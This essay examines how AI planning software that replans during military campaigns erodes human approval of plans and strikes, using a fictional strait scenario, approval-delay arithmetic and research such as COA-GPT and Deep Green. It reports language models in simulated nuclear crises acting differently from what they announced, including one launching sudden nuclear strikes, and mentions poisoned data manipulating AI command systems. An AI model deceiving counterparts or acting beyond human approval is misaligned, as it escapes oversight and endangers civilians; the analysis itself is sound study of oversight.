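# Human intervention in AI-run military campaigns when planning and execution merge

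## What separates planning a military campaign from carrying it out?

A military campaign is a series of linked operations that serve one strategic aim over days, weeks or months. Armed forces have long separated planning from execution. A headquarters staff studies the problem and writes a plan, and forces act only after a commander approves it. Artificial intelligence (AI) disrupts this sequence because software can now propose military plans and revise them during the fighting. Nobody has publicly documented a campaign that machines planned and executed entirely. But software has taken over parts of the work, and each part it takes over may leave people less time to review a decision and stop it.

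### Levels of war and the contents of a plan

Officers distinguish three levels of war. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders set aims and commit resources. At the operational level, headquarters plan campaigns and run them. At the tactical level, units fight, as when a battalion takes a beach or an aircrew bombs an airfield. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues for the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes the job at the operational level as translating strategic objectives into tactical activity. They tested planning software on the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943, which illustrates all three levels. Allied governments decided to invade the island, an operational headquarters decided where the armies would land and what sea and air support they would have, and battalions and aircrews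 fought the battles that followed. Operational planners are usually under less time pressure than tactical ones, but they have to deal with many actors, ambiguous information and unforeseen events.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, the US armed forces' planning manual, sets out seven steps. After a formal start, the staff analyses the mission to establish what higher authority wants and what stands in the way. It then develops several courses of action, or possible ways of carrying out the mission, plays them through in wargames and compares them. The commander approves one in the sixth step, and the staff turns it into a plan or an order in the seventh. *Artificial Intelligence and Operational-Level Planning* (Branch, 2018) traces the US Army's own version of this method to a 1972 field manual. Branch, then an Army major, writes that many of a staff's estimates rest on experience,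 knowledge of doctrine and "some best guesses".

A finished plan includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. It describes the chosen course of action, usually divided into phases, such as winning control of the air before a landing. It also marks decision points, when the commander expects to have to make a choice, and includes prepared alternatives called branches and sequels. A branch is an option for a change in circumstances during an operation, such as bringing supplies in over the beaches if the enemy wrecks the port. A sequel is the next operation, which the commander chooses based on how the current one ends. In an earlier edition of their manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treated whole contingency plans as branches and sequels of a standing campaign plan. A plan can therefore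 cover some surprises, but only those the staff thought of and had time to work out.

### Where people approve things

A military campaign runs in a cycle. Staffs plan, then forces prepare by moving, stocking up and rehearsing before they carry out the plan. Throughout, the headquarters assesses whether its actions are having the intended effect and uses that assessment in the next plan. People give approval at several points in the cycle, and each approval is narrower than the one before.

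The commander first chooses a course of action. An order then makes the plan binding on subordinates. The next step is choosing targets, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) gives the clearest public account of who decides what in that step. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves broad sets of targets, and staff officers develop individual targets within them. A Target Validation Board, which the operation's commander or a delegate chairs, then checks each target against the commander's aims, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when the military may use force). Operations, intelligence and legal staff support the board. Other specialists match weapons to the targets and estimate the harm to civilians. Finally, the commander approves a prioritized list, which serves as a formal order to the air, land and sea commands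 to engage the targets on it. Some targets are so sensitive that national governments or NATO's strategic level must also review them.

The last approval is for the individual strike. NATO calls the power to approve an attack "target engagement authority", and a commander who holds it may be able to delegate it, depending on the kind of target, the risk and the likely harm to civilians. Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, once the joint commander has approved the planned missions, the air commander delegates engagement authority to the crews who fly them. The crews must follow the rules of engagement and any special instructions, but they do not normally need a second approval from headquarters.

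So even when humans run the whole system, one senior person's signature covers many later attacks. That comes close to a standing approval, meaning a single human approval of a plan or a set of limits that covers later actions nobody reviews individually. The difference is that a crew still drops each bomb and can notice that a lorry park on the list has become a refugee camp.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

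How much checking a target gets depends heavily on when someone finds it. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that a staff knows about early enough to include in a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up, or become important, after execution has begun. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* earlier called these "planned" and "immediate". Both methods can apply to fixed or mobile targets, and the Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. A staff can schedule attacks on many mobile targets, while a building that analysts have watched for weeks may become a target only when a certain person walks in. NATO calls a prepared target with no fixed attack time "on-call". The staff plans the attack deliberately, and the forces usually carry it out by the dynamic method.

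The air tasking cycle produces a daily air tasking order, which tells aircraft what to do. Staffs usually take 72 to 96 hours to develop each order, and crews carry it out over 24 hours. Because a new order starts every day, about five are in progress at once. On a Wednesday, crews fly Wednesday's order while staff officers assess the results of Tuesday's, write up Thursday's, match weapons to targets for Friday's and set objectives for Saturday's.

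If a missile launcher appears at noon on Wednesday, officers cannot wait until Saturday to strike it. The combat operations division, the part of the air headquarters that runs the current day, redirects aircraft already in the air or on alert. NATO still calls for unexpected targets to be developed, validated and prioritized, but within the current operations period, usually a single day. It also accepts that hitting a fleeting, high-priority target may mean taking more risk. In a further case, which NATO calls combat engagement, events move too fast for either advance planning or this same-day process.

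### What the pause is for

The days between choosing a target, such as a bridge, and attacking it give analysts time to ask whether destroying it would help the campaign. NATO states that targeting needs considerable lead time for detailed analysis and specialist advice, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement. The services can also use the time to coordinate, so that they do not attack the same target or get in each other's way. Responsibility also becomes traceable, because NATO's operation plan specifies who may validate targets and who may approve attacks, and any restriction a commander places on a target must state who may lift it.

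The Air Force also describes how staff can lose this distance when they get caught up in the daily rhythm and fixate on tactical detail. Execution then becomes "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy", in which officers still make decisions quickly but have lost sight of what the decisions are for.

The Air Force says the cycle takes three or four days mainly because of time and distance: commanders need to know far enough ahead which aircraft and crews they will require, and every part of the force has to fit its needs into the same order. The delay wasn't designed as a safeguard, but lawyers and commanders do much of their checking during time that logistics and staff work would take up anyway. If software shortens the staff work, it also shortens the time for checking unless somebody decides to keep that time.

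### Replanning during execution

Military planning has always continued after the fighting starts. Turner and colleagues point out that managing an operation's execution is partly planning, done over shorter periods and usually by adapting plans the headquarters made earlier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the planning process recursive rather than linear and expect a command to revise its plans while it carries them out.

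Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, also treat planning as something that continues through execution, but they criticize existing practice much more sharply. Writing from a Finnish perspective, they fault traditional staffs for having to predict enemy actions well in advance because they can respond so little once combat begins. That criticism is fair to a rigid headquarters but overstates the case against the manuals, which include dynamic targeting and branches so that a force can respond. People could not, however, rework a whole campaign plan every few minutes. Liikola and Blomvall expect groups of AI agents to make something like continuous replanning possible, with adjustments in the middle of combat "provided sufficient authorization", which is a very important condition.

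The line between planning and execution also blurs for an older reason. Most Western armed forces aspire to mission command, a style of leadership in which the superior states what to achieve and subordinates decide how. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea to the Prussian army of the 19th century, when distances and speeds had grown too great for one headquarters to direct a battle. The American air force colonel John Boyd likened it to a contract in which the subordinate promises to serve the superior's intent and in return gets wide freedom over the means. The article objects to describing mission command with the common shorthand "centralised planning and decentralised execution", because even the rigid Russian style of command leaves execution to subordinates. Under mission command, the centre sets only the intent, so a captain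 who finds the bridge down and picks another crossing is making a plan that no superior has approved.

Superiors have always let others fill in the "how", but handing replanning to software differs from mission command in two ways. Mission command gives that freedom to an officer who has trained in the same institution as the superior, who can recognise that an order has stopped making sense, and whom a court can punish. The article stresses that judges can convict a commander who gets it wrong, but not a machine. The other difference is speed. A captain replans one company's crossing in minutes or hours, while software might reassign many units at once, faster than their commander can read the list.

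### Loops, decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of the argument about who replans, and how fast, draws on Boyd's model of decision-making as a loop of four steps. A pilot or a headquarters observes what is happening, orients (makes sense of it using training, culture and experience), decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop starts again. Boyd held that the side that completes its loop faster and more coherently gains the advantage, ideally to the point where the opponent's decision-making breaks down. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* applies the model to AI and identifies uses for software at every step, from filtering sensor data to steering drones. It also stresses that orientation was the centre of Boyd's theory. A force that speeds up the other steps but neglects orientation may only reach bad decisions sooner.

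The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds it in a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems by whether they contained a person. For weapons, most people use the definitions that the campaign group Human Rights Watch set out in 2012. With a human *in* the loop, the machine attacks only on a person's command. With a human *on* the loop, it can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. For a whole campaign, the same terms describe whether a person must approve each action, can watch and stop actions, or has no part once the system is running.

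DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to stop using the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". His main complaint is that which term applies depends on how one defines the loop. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same ambiguity arises when a fighter pilot gives a general instruction to an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counted a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop, while others would say that person is on the loop. DiNapoli adds that the terms don't set a minimum level of human involvement. An officer who studies a strike for an hour and one who clicks "approve" after two seconds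 are both in the loop.

His complaint applies especially well to campaigns. Suppose a commander approves a plan on Monday, an officer watches on Tuesday as software assigns strikes under it, and that night a drone selects a tank to attack on its own. The human is in the loop for the plan, on the loop for the assignments and out of the loop for the tank. All three descriptions are accurate, and an official could choose whichever sounded best. The terms are still usable, but only if the person using them says which decision they describe.

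A related distinction is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system, which may not control any weapon, analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who decides. An autonomous weapon system, which may have no information about the wider campaign, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. The distinction is less clear in practice because people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A headquarters might have no autonomous weapons, and its crews might release every bomb by hand, while software chose the targets and their order and a tired officer agreed to each proposal.

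## How does AI planning software join planning to execution?

AI planning software keeps replanning while forces are already acting, and it can send each new plan to units in a form that they or their machines carry out directly. A human staff replans too, but each round takes hours of checking, meetings and drafting.

### A human staff on day two

An enemy has closed a strait by mining it and placing truck-mounted anti-ship missile launchers along the northern shore. A coalition commander approves a six-day plan to reopen it. Aircraft will attack the launchers on days one and two, minesweepers will clear a channel on days three and four, and warships will escort the first tankers through on days five and six. When lawyers reviewed the plan, the launchers stood on open coast and the staff expected few civilian casualties.

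At 06:00 on day two, a drone films eight launchers driving into a port town and parking in warehouses by the quay. The plan has no branch for this. *Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation* (Hill, 2001) describes how an event that the plan left out usually forces the planners into "reactive mode". Intelligence officers spend the morning confirming the report. Planners then draft three options: bomb the warehouses, keep the minesweepers out of range until the launchers leave, or clear a different channel along the southern shore. A lawyer asks who lives near the quay. At 17:00 the commander decides to hold the minesweepers back for a day and watch the roads out of town, and by 20:00 every unit has the new order.

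The force took fourteen hours to respond, and the launchers could have moved again in that time. But the commander heard the lawyer's question before deciding, and the units carried out the option the commander chose.

### The planning loop

For planning software, the same morning would be one more pass through a loop it was already running. In each pass, it estimates the situation, generates courses of action, simulates them, chooses one, issues tasks to units, monitors the results and revises the plan. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes the early steps in detail. Two of the three researchers work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. They have proposed the design but not yet tested it in simulation.

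Their software would estimate the situation by starting from a template of how the enemy normally deploys, fitting it to the terrain, and correcting it with reports from drones, radars and patrols. Observers never see every enemy unit, so a generative model infers the rest. The resulting map shows observed units in solid lines and inferred units in dashed lines. In the strait, the eight launchers would appear in solid lines, and their command post and reload trucks perhaps in dashed ones. Park and colleagues warn that a poor estimate of the enemy leads to a poor plan.

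To generate courses of action, a language model first extracts the mission, its purpose and any limits from the higher headquarters' written order. The software then combines units, routes and objectives into candidate plans. Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate every possible option if it has good data on routes and forces, but their example is a single battalion taking a hill and a road. The claim is hard to believe for a campaign, which has far more combinations than a computer can list.

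The software then simulates each candidate against the enemy's most likely course of action. For the operational level, Park and colleagues recommend a coarse map of squares or hexagons and a single number for each unit's combat power, because modelling every soldier in a theatre would be impractical. The port town might then be one hexagon that doesn't show who lives by the quay. The simulated enemy is also only a guess about the real one. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls Clausewitz's point that two opponents act on each other, so neither can predict the effects of its own actions with certainty.

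The software scores candidate courses of action on probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends the best. Park and colleagues want it to display its reasons, and they insist that commanders keep the final authority. Keeping that authority is a decision about design and policy, because a program that can rank courses of action can also select the top one without a commander's approval.

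The next step turns the chosen course of action into tasks, such as a patrol route for a drone or a holding area for a minesweeper. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, expect forces made up mostly of robots. They describe the US Army Research Laboratory's goal of a system that by 2035 will produce "specific, detailed commands to control autonomous assets".

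AI planning software can join planning to execution by monitoring an operation and revising the plan as it unfolds. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes a future Army tool that staffs would use both for the first plan and during operations. It would run continuously, compare its predictions with progress on the battlefield and generate adjustments. People would make the final selection, but the selected plan "could continue to be updated" as conditions changed. In the paper's fictional example, the enemy has jammed a major's radios. The tool reports that the current plan has become a poor one and ranks three replacements by expected success. The major, who has a few minutes to choose, studies two of them and orders one.

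### Receding-horizon planning

Engineers have a precise form of this loop, which they call receding-horizon planning or model predictive control. It has long run chemical plants and oil refineries. At time t the software holds an estimate s(t) of the situation. It looks for the sequence of H actions, a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1), that gives the highest value of

E[ r(s(t), a(t)) + r(s(t+1), a(t+1)) + … + r(s(t+H−1), a(t+H−1)) + V(s(t+H)) ]

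Here E is the expected value under a model of how each situation leads to the next once the force and the enemy have both acted. The function r scores each step, for instance by adding points for a destroyed launcher and subtracting them for a lost ship. V is a rough estimate of how good the position will be after H steps, since the software cannot search to the end of the war.

The force then carries out only a(t). Sensors report the new situation s(t+1), and the software discards the rest of the sequence and optimizes again over the H steps from t+1. The planning horizon stays H steps ahead however long the operation lasts.

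Suppose that each step lasts four hours and H is 6, so that each plan covers a day. At 08:00 a commander reads and approves six steps, the last of which begins at 04:00 the next morning. The software replans that last step at 12:00, 16:00, 20:00, midnight and 04:00, so the force carries out the sixth version, while the commander approved the first. The six versions may be identical if events go as the model predicted. But they may differ even then, because each new plan extends four hours further into the future, and the added hours can make a different action better. Only the 08:00 step is sure to go ahead as approved, and the other five are a forecast of what the software will do.

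The commander's aim enters this calculation through r. If the staff scored only launchers and ships, the software's plans would ignore the town, however often it revised them. Liikola and Blomvall expect objectives to change as people and software keep planning together, rather than remain fixed endpoints. r would then change during the campaign, so an early approval would no longer settle even the operation's purpose.

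Military researchers took up the method in the late 1990s, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on managing an air campaign by continuously optimizing and re-optimizing aircraft routes and activities, as Narayanan and colleagues describe it. For that project, Jelinek (2002), in *Model Predictive Risk Control of Military Operations*, examined whether control theory could make operations more stable and agile. Honeywell engineers worked on the same problem, and Kreichauf, Bedros and colleagues (2001), in *Simulation and modeling for military air operations*, extended model predictive control to the air commander's job of setting a sequence of tasks at each location and correcting it during execution against an enemy.

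### From early AI planners to "living plans"

AI researchers mixed planning with execution mostly for reasons unrelated to war. *Planning for Contingencies*, a 1996 paper about a program called Cassandra, compares two approaches. Cassandra wrote contingent plans, which state in advance what to do for each result of an observation. Other programs, beginning with IPEM in 1988, planned as far as they could, carried out some steps, and then planned again using the new information. This avoided planning for events that never happened, but lost some of the advantages of planning ahead.

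Another reason to join planning to execution is that it can reduce computation. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (Dearden, 2013), which was written in the 1990s and put online later, describes a program that acts while it is still building its plan. The program searches to a fixed depth and uses a rough estimate of value beyond that, as V does above. Acting early also shrinks the search, because after each action the program can ignore the results that did not occur. Dearden reports plans close to the best possible with much less computation.

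*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) gives some of the reasons why carrying out a plan was harder than making one. A planner can describe an action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it, but describing "clear the channel" this way gives a minesweeper very little information about how to do it. Acting in an open and changing environment also requires different ways of gathering information and making decisions. Engineers therefore built separate models for planning and acting, and had trouble keeping them consistent. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) presents a system that uses one set of detailed models for both. This removes the inconsistency, but a reviewer may then have to read the plan in as much detail as the machine's own instructions.

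With Deep Green, DARPA set out to apply these ideas in software for commanders. It sought proposals in July 2007, according to Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007). According to the agency's request, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, a component called Commander's Associate would turn a commander's sketch and spoken comments into a course of action for a brigade. Another, Blitzkrieg, would quickly simulate many futures that could follow from it. A third, Crystal Ball, would arrange these futures in a graph and use reports from the battle to update the likelihood of each. It would delete futures that had become very improbable and prompt the commander for options to meet those that were becoming more likely.

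The contractor SAIC built a version of the simulation component. According to Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, it divided a plan at points where events could go different ways and focused its computing power on the most likely futures. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess* (2008) describes the whole system as one that "interleaves anticipatory planning with adaptive execution".

Deep Green was meant to keep people as the main source of options. DARPA wrote that leaders in the field generally did not want machine-generated courses of action, and it planned only modest work on them at first, mainly variations on what humans had proposed. In its long-term vision, both the commander and the computer would generate options. The design therefore ran planning and monitoring together but left the choice to the commander. In the strait, Crystal Ball might have detected on day one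 that the launchers were heading for the town and prompted the staff to write a branch while they still had a night to do it. Defense Industry Daily was cautious about the prospects because nearly every earlier system of this type had failed to help without also becoming a crutch or a distraction.

Narayanan and colleagues, who had worked on several of those earlier systems, write that each needed a rigid description of the problem, and that adding a new weapon or tactic meant long and expensive rewriting by hand. They turned to deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error over many simulated battles. Their "artificial commander" fought a simulated brigade-scale battle in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. At each time step, the trained program took in the state of the battle and put out actions, so software of this kind can fight without writing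 a plan that a commander could approve.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) returned to written plans and used the same battle. It used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model long since replaced by newer ones. The model was given short extracts from doctrine, the mission, a description of four bridges and a list of every unit with its position. It produced a named plan with a summary and one command for each of the sixteen friendly units. Each command was either to move to a point and fight whatever the unit met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. A person could then ask for changes, using ordinary language. First drafts took seconds, and a final plan took a few minutes, including the person's comments.

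After the human approved the plan, COA-GPT ran it in the game and reported the scores. A commander who used it as designed would therefore approve a plan before seeing how it did in simulation. The US planning manual puts the wargame before the commander's approval.

Goecks and Waytowich present rapid updating during missions as one of COA-GPT's strengths, but their experiment did not test it. Each unit kept its opening command to the end of the battle. The enemy's ground units drove to fixed positions and stayed there, and the human feedback consisted of two comments that the researchers had written beforehand. COA-GPT's side lost more units on average than the other methods did, which included a human expert and earlier learning programs. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the fixed orders may be the reason, since every other method could issue commands throughout the battle. If they are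 right, the result supports replanning during execution, but it does not show how well a language model would do it.

Park and colleagues propose a design that includes what that experiment left out. Its picture of the enemy updates through planning, preparation and execution, and each simulation starts from the latest version. They propose automating the preparation and execution phases later, and they think the combined system might exceed human abilities.

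The American company Scale AI makes a bolder claim in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on its website. Tadross and Jonker (2026) promise "living plans" that "self-heal as the battlefield changes". They want commanders to move from being in the loop to being on it, setting strategic intent while software agents do the work. The post describes the company's own products and gives no test results. Some of the capabilities are still in the future, such as agents that "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight. That would be much faster than taking two years to write a plan, but much slower than the pace of a battle.

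### When replanning outruns approval

Planning and execution can merge in timing, authority and content. They merge in timing when the software revises a plan faster than people can approve it.

Suppose that the coalition's software revises its plan every 5 minutes and that approval takes 40 minutes. At 06:00 on day two, it proposes bombing the warehouses by the quay, and the proposal goes to the targeting staff and a lawyer. At 06:20, a drone films the launchers leaving the warehouses for a street beside the hospital. The 06:25 plan drops the strike and holds the minesweepers back. At 06:40, after the software has revised the plan eight times, the staff approves the original proposal to bomb the warehouses, which are now empty.

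If a revision takes R minutes and an approval takes A, the software produces about A/R new versions while people consider one. This ratio has risen because R has fallen. Defence Industry Europe's *Raytheon Intelligence & Space to gamify master air attack planning for USAF* reports a contractor's claim that its software will cut the planning of an air attack from an average of 36 hours to four. A 40-minute approval adds about 2 per cent to a 36-hour planning job and 17 per cent to a four-hour one. If replanning takes 5 minutes, the same approval takes eight times as long as the replanning itself.

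The coalition could make the software wait for each approval, but the force would then change course at most once every 40 minutes, and seven of every eight revisions would go unused. Each approval would also still rest on information that was 40 minutes old. With eight review teams, each could take one revision, much as an air headquarters works on several daily orders at once, but every answer would still arrive 40 minutes late.

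The force could also act on revisions that nobody has approved. It would respond quickly, but the review would only record what had already happened.

The remaining possibility is a standing approval. Before the operation, the commander might have authorized attacks on any anti-ship launcher within 20 kilometres of the strait. Everyone who agreed to that wording was picturing launchers on an open coast, but it also covers a launcher parked beside a hospital unless someone had excluded towns beforehand.

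The arithmetic can overstate the problem, because most revisions in a real operation might only swap one aircraft for another or shift a patrol by a few minutes, and a commander would not want to see those. People might keep up if only important changes needed approval. But the software would then have to identify the important changes, and a program that represented the town as a single hexagon could easily classify the move from the quay to the hospital as minor.

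### When the plan is already an order

When people run the whole system, subordinate staffs and crews work out how to carry out the commander's plan, and someone can object at each stage. Authority over planning and execution merges when the planning software's output goes straight to units as tasks.

In COA-GPT, no subordinate had to interpret the plan before it was executed. The plan was a structured text file with one command per unit, and a small program translated those commands into moves in a simulation game. This is unremarkable in a simulation, but a similar file could direct uncrewed boats or drones that accept commands in that form. McDowell and colleagues consider more detailed plans an advantage because lower-level units could adopt them faster. But much of the time saved is time a brigade or squadron staff would have spent working through the plan for itself, when it might have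 found mistakes.

Suppose the software's 06:00 plan for the strait gives one warehouse to a fighter crew and another to an attack drone. The drone receives only coordinates and a time. The crew receives a message, and if they see families on the quay, they can ask whether headquarters knows about them.

Software that connects planning directly to execution can still hold every task until an officer accepts it, and Park and colleagues would require something like this. But when the plan is already in the machines' own format, the approval step is a setting in the software. Someone short of time can switch it off for one class of task, and the rest of the system will work as before.

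### When nobody can read the whole plan

A headquarters might try to avoid the race between revision and approval by having everything approved in advance. The software would write a contingent plan, as Cassandra did, with a response to each action the enemy might take. People could then study the plan at their own pace before the operation. This merges planning and execution in content, because the plan already contains decisions that a staff would otherwise have made during the fighting.

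Such plans grow very fast. If the enemy has 5 possible responses at each of 6 steps, the plan contains 5⁶, or 15,625, paths. Many paths share their early steps, so the plan has only 3,906 separate instructions (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). An officer who spent one minute on each would need 65 hours to read them all, without sleeping or comparing any two. An enemy with a navy, an air force and eight trucks that can use any road would have many more than five possible responses.

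The commander would therefore approve a summary, which might accurately describe the plan as suppressing missile launchers while limiting harm to civilians. One of the 3,906 instructions might order drones to attack at once if launchers enter the port town before the minesweepers have cleared the channel. If that happened on day two, the drones would attack within minutes. The software would not need to replan or seek approval, because the response was already in the plan the commander signed before the operation.

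Good summaries could make this less dangerous. Thousands of instructions may follow from a few rules, and a staff could have the software list every branch that puts a weapon into a town. Deep Green's method of deleting improbable futures would also shorten the plan. But the deletions would depend on the software's estimate of what was improbable, and software whose data showed those launchers only on open coast might have assigned a very low probability to their being in the port town.

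## Why do an opponent's reactions push commanders to let machines replan?

The coalition in the strait could avoid most of these difficulties by having its software replan only once a day, which would give people hours to read each version. But a plan depends on beliefs about where the enemy is and what it can do, so it loses value as the enemy adapts. The approved strike on the empty warehouses lost its value this way.

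### How long a plan stays valid

Suppose the enemy changes its dispositions (where its forces are and what they are ready to do) every 60 minutes, and each change makes the coalition's current plan useless. The software produces a new plan 5 minutes after each change. Units that act on it at once can use it for 55 minutes, but if a person first spends 20 minutes approving it, they can use it for only 35.

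The enemy then speeds up and changes its dispositions every 20 minutes. Without approval, each plan is valid for 15 of those 20 minutes. If plans need approval, they take 25 minutes to reach the units, and the enemy has moved again by then, so they are never valid. In general, if the enemy changes every T minutes, planning takes P minutes and approval takes A minutes, a plan is valid for T − P − A minutes of each interval, or never if that is zero or less.

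| Enemy changes every | Plan valid without approval | Plan valid with 20-minute approval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 355 minutes (99%) | 335 minutes (93%) |
| 60 minutes | 55 minutes (92%) | 35 minutes (58%) |
| 25 minutes | 20 minutes (80%) | never |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes (75%) | never |

Against an enemy who changes every six hours, approval takes up about 6 per cent of the time between changes, which most commanders would accept. If the enemy changes every 25 minutes or less, an approved plan is out of date by the time it is ready. Faster software would hardly help, because the reviewer causes most of the delay. If planning took 1 minute instead of 5, an approved plan would still take 21 minutes, too long against an enemy who changes every 20. An enemy who knew how long approval took could also deliberately increase the pressure on commanders by moving slightly more often than every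 25 minutes.

The coalition's human staff took fourteen hours to respond to the launchers in the port, which would be too late in every row of the table. A force that automates its planning but keeps its reviewers can therefore be far better off than before, until its opponent speeds up too.

This arithmetic assumes that reviewed and unreviewed plans are equally good. If reviewers catch mistakes, review can be worth the delay. Against the 60-minute enemy, the reviewed plan runs for 35 minutes and the unreviewed one for 55, so review is better if the unreviewed plan achieves less than 64 per cent (35/55) as much per minute as the reviewed one. Against the 20-minute enemy, the reviewed plan never runs, so review is worthwhile only if the unreviewed plans would do more harm than good.

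The model also assumes that forces can move as fast as their headquarters decides. If aircraft need 30 minutes to reach a target, they arrive too late against the 20-minute enemy with or without approval, so skipping approval gains nothing. Against the 60-minute enemy, the same flight leaves 25 useful minutes without approval and 5 with it, so slow movement can also make commanders more impatient with review. Real plans also seldom expire all at once; a plan to clear a channel, for example, is still mostly sound after one launcher has moved.

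### The argument from speed

Boyd's theory also holds that the slower side keeps responding to moves that are already over. On this view, a 20-minute review gives the enemy 20 minutes to invalidate the next plan. Waiting can also lead to deaths, because a launcher may sink a tanker while a reviewer is still considering whether to attack the launcher.

Commanders have already seen the delay move from analysing data to reviewing targets. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas, the retired general Michael Kurilla said that the need to gather and analyse data partly limited the pace of US operations in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Data analytics and later AI loosened that limit. US Central Command, which Kurilla led, built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and it then needed more people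 to review and approve them. Kurilla's figure is good evidence that US forces can strike faster, but not that faster strikes help achieve a war's aim.

In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means how closely an AI system does what people intend.) Both phrases are about how quickly the department adopts and updates AI, and neither orders anyone to shorten the review of a plan. But the same passage treats cycle time as a decisive variable. One of the strategy's projects will develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.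 Officers whose superiors measure speed have a reason to see approval as a delay.

Gary Corn, a lawyer who used to advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the issue is how fast to proceed despite the danger, and that the Pentagon has chosen to move very fast. He worries mainly about whether commanders can predict and control what they put into operation.

According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, supporters of speed argue that adversaries are automating and that a force that fails to keep pace accepts a disadvantage that leads to defeat. The essay calls this logic incomplete rather than wrong. It argues that restraint holds alliances together and keeps voters willing to support a war, so a democracy that gives up its oversight to gain speed also loses an advantage.

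### What else sets the pace

Planning is often not the slowest part of a campaign. The US Air Force attributes most of the length of its three- or four-day tasking cycle to time and distance, and software doesn't reduce the distances.

Munitions set another limit. Suppose the coalition has 60 long-range missiles in the region, and a ship with more is ten days away. If each plan fires two missiles and the software writes a new plan every 5 minutes, the coalition runs out in two and a half hours. Replanning faster also doesn't shorten the two days the minesweepers need to clear a channel, and it delays them if each new plan sends them to a different stretch of water. Fast planning matters most when little has to be moved into position, as in cyberattacks, jamming and missile defence, or when drones are already overhead.

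Political judgments can take even longer. The War on the Rocks essay says that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In its example, intelligence officers have found an enemy commander in a compound near a site of great cultural importance. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is in talks with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire through a back channel that took months to set up. Killing him would almost certainly end those talks. He then prepares to leave, and nobody knows where he is going.

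A faster planner would force that choice sooner without making it easier. Delay has a drawback too, because the target is about to disappear and a decision-maker who waits for certainty has in effect decided not to strike.

### Deceiving a fast planner

An enemy can also exploit a planner's speed. Suppose it wheels inflatable launchers out of sheds along the northern shore, one at a time, and hides each again after 10 minutes. Software that replans every 5 minutes sends drones after all of them. A headquarters that needs 25 minutes never reacts, because each decoy is gone before anyone can approve an attack. Under the validity model, the headquarters' inaction would be a failure, because every change in the enemy's dispositions is treated as real. By repeating this, the enemy could learn which sightings attract the drones, then show a decoy in the east just before the real launchers fire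 in the west.

Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, cites a tabletop exercise which found that nuclear command systems using AI could be maliciously manipulated, including through faked recordings and poisoned data. Militaries could also use machines to deceive. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the use of autonomous vessels for deception as an example of over-eager adoption that could lead to unintended escalation.

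An opponent's record can mislead language models too. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced its intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but in the middle range of escalation it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents failed to adapt even though they had this record in memory.

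In another game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a wide campaign of nuclear strikes on the 19th. Its opponent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had just cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through and predicted a conventional attack. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this or changed its behaviour as the deadline approached. Either way, Gemini's prediction failed because GPT-5.2 no longer behaved as it had in earlier turns.

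Slow human review does not always catch deception. German commanders had weeks to study the false papers that British intelligence planted on a corpse before the invasion of Sicily, and still believed they were genuine. Extra time helps much less against a ruse designed to survive inspection than against one that lasts ten minutes.

### When both sides automate

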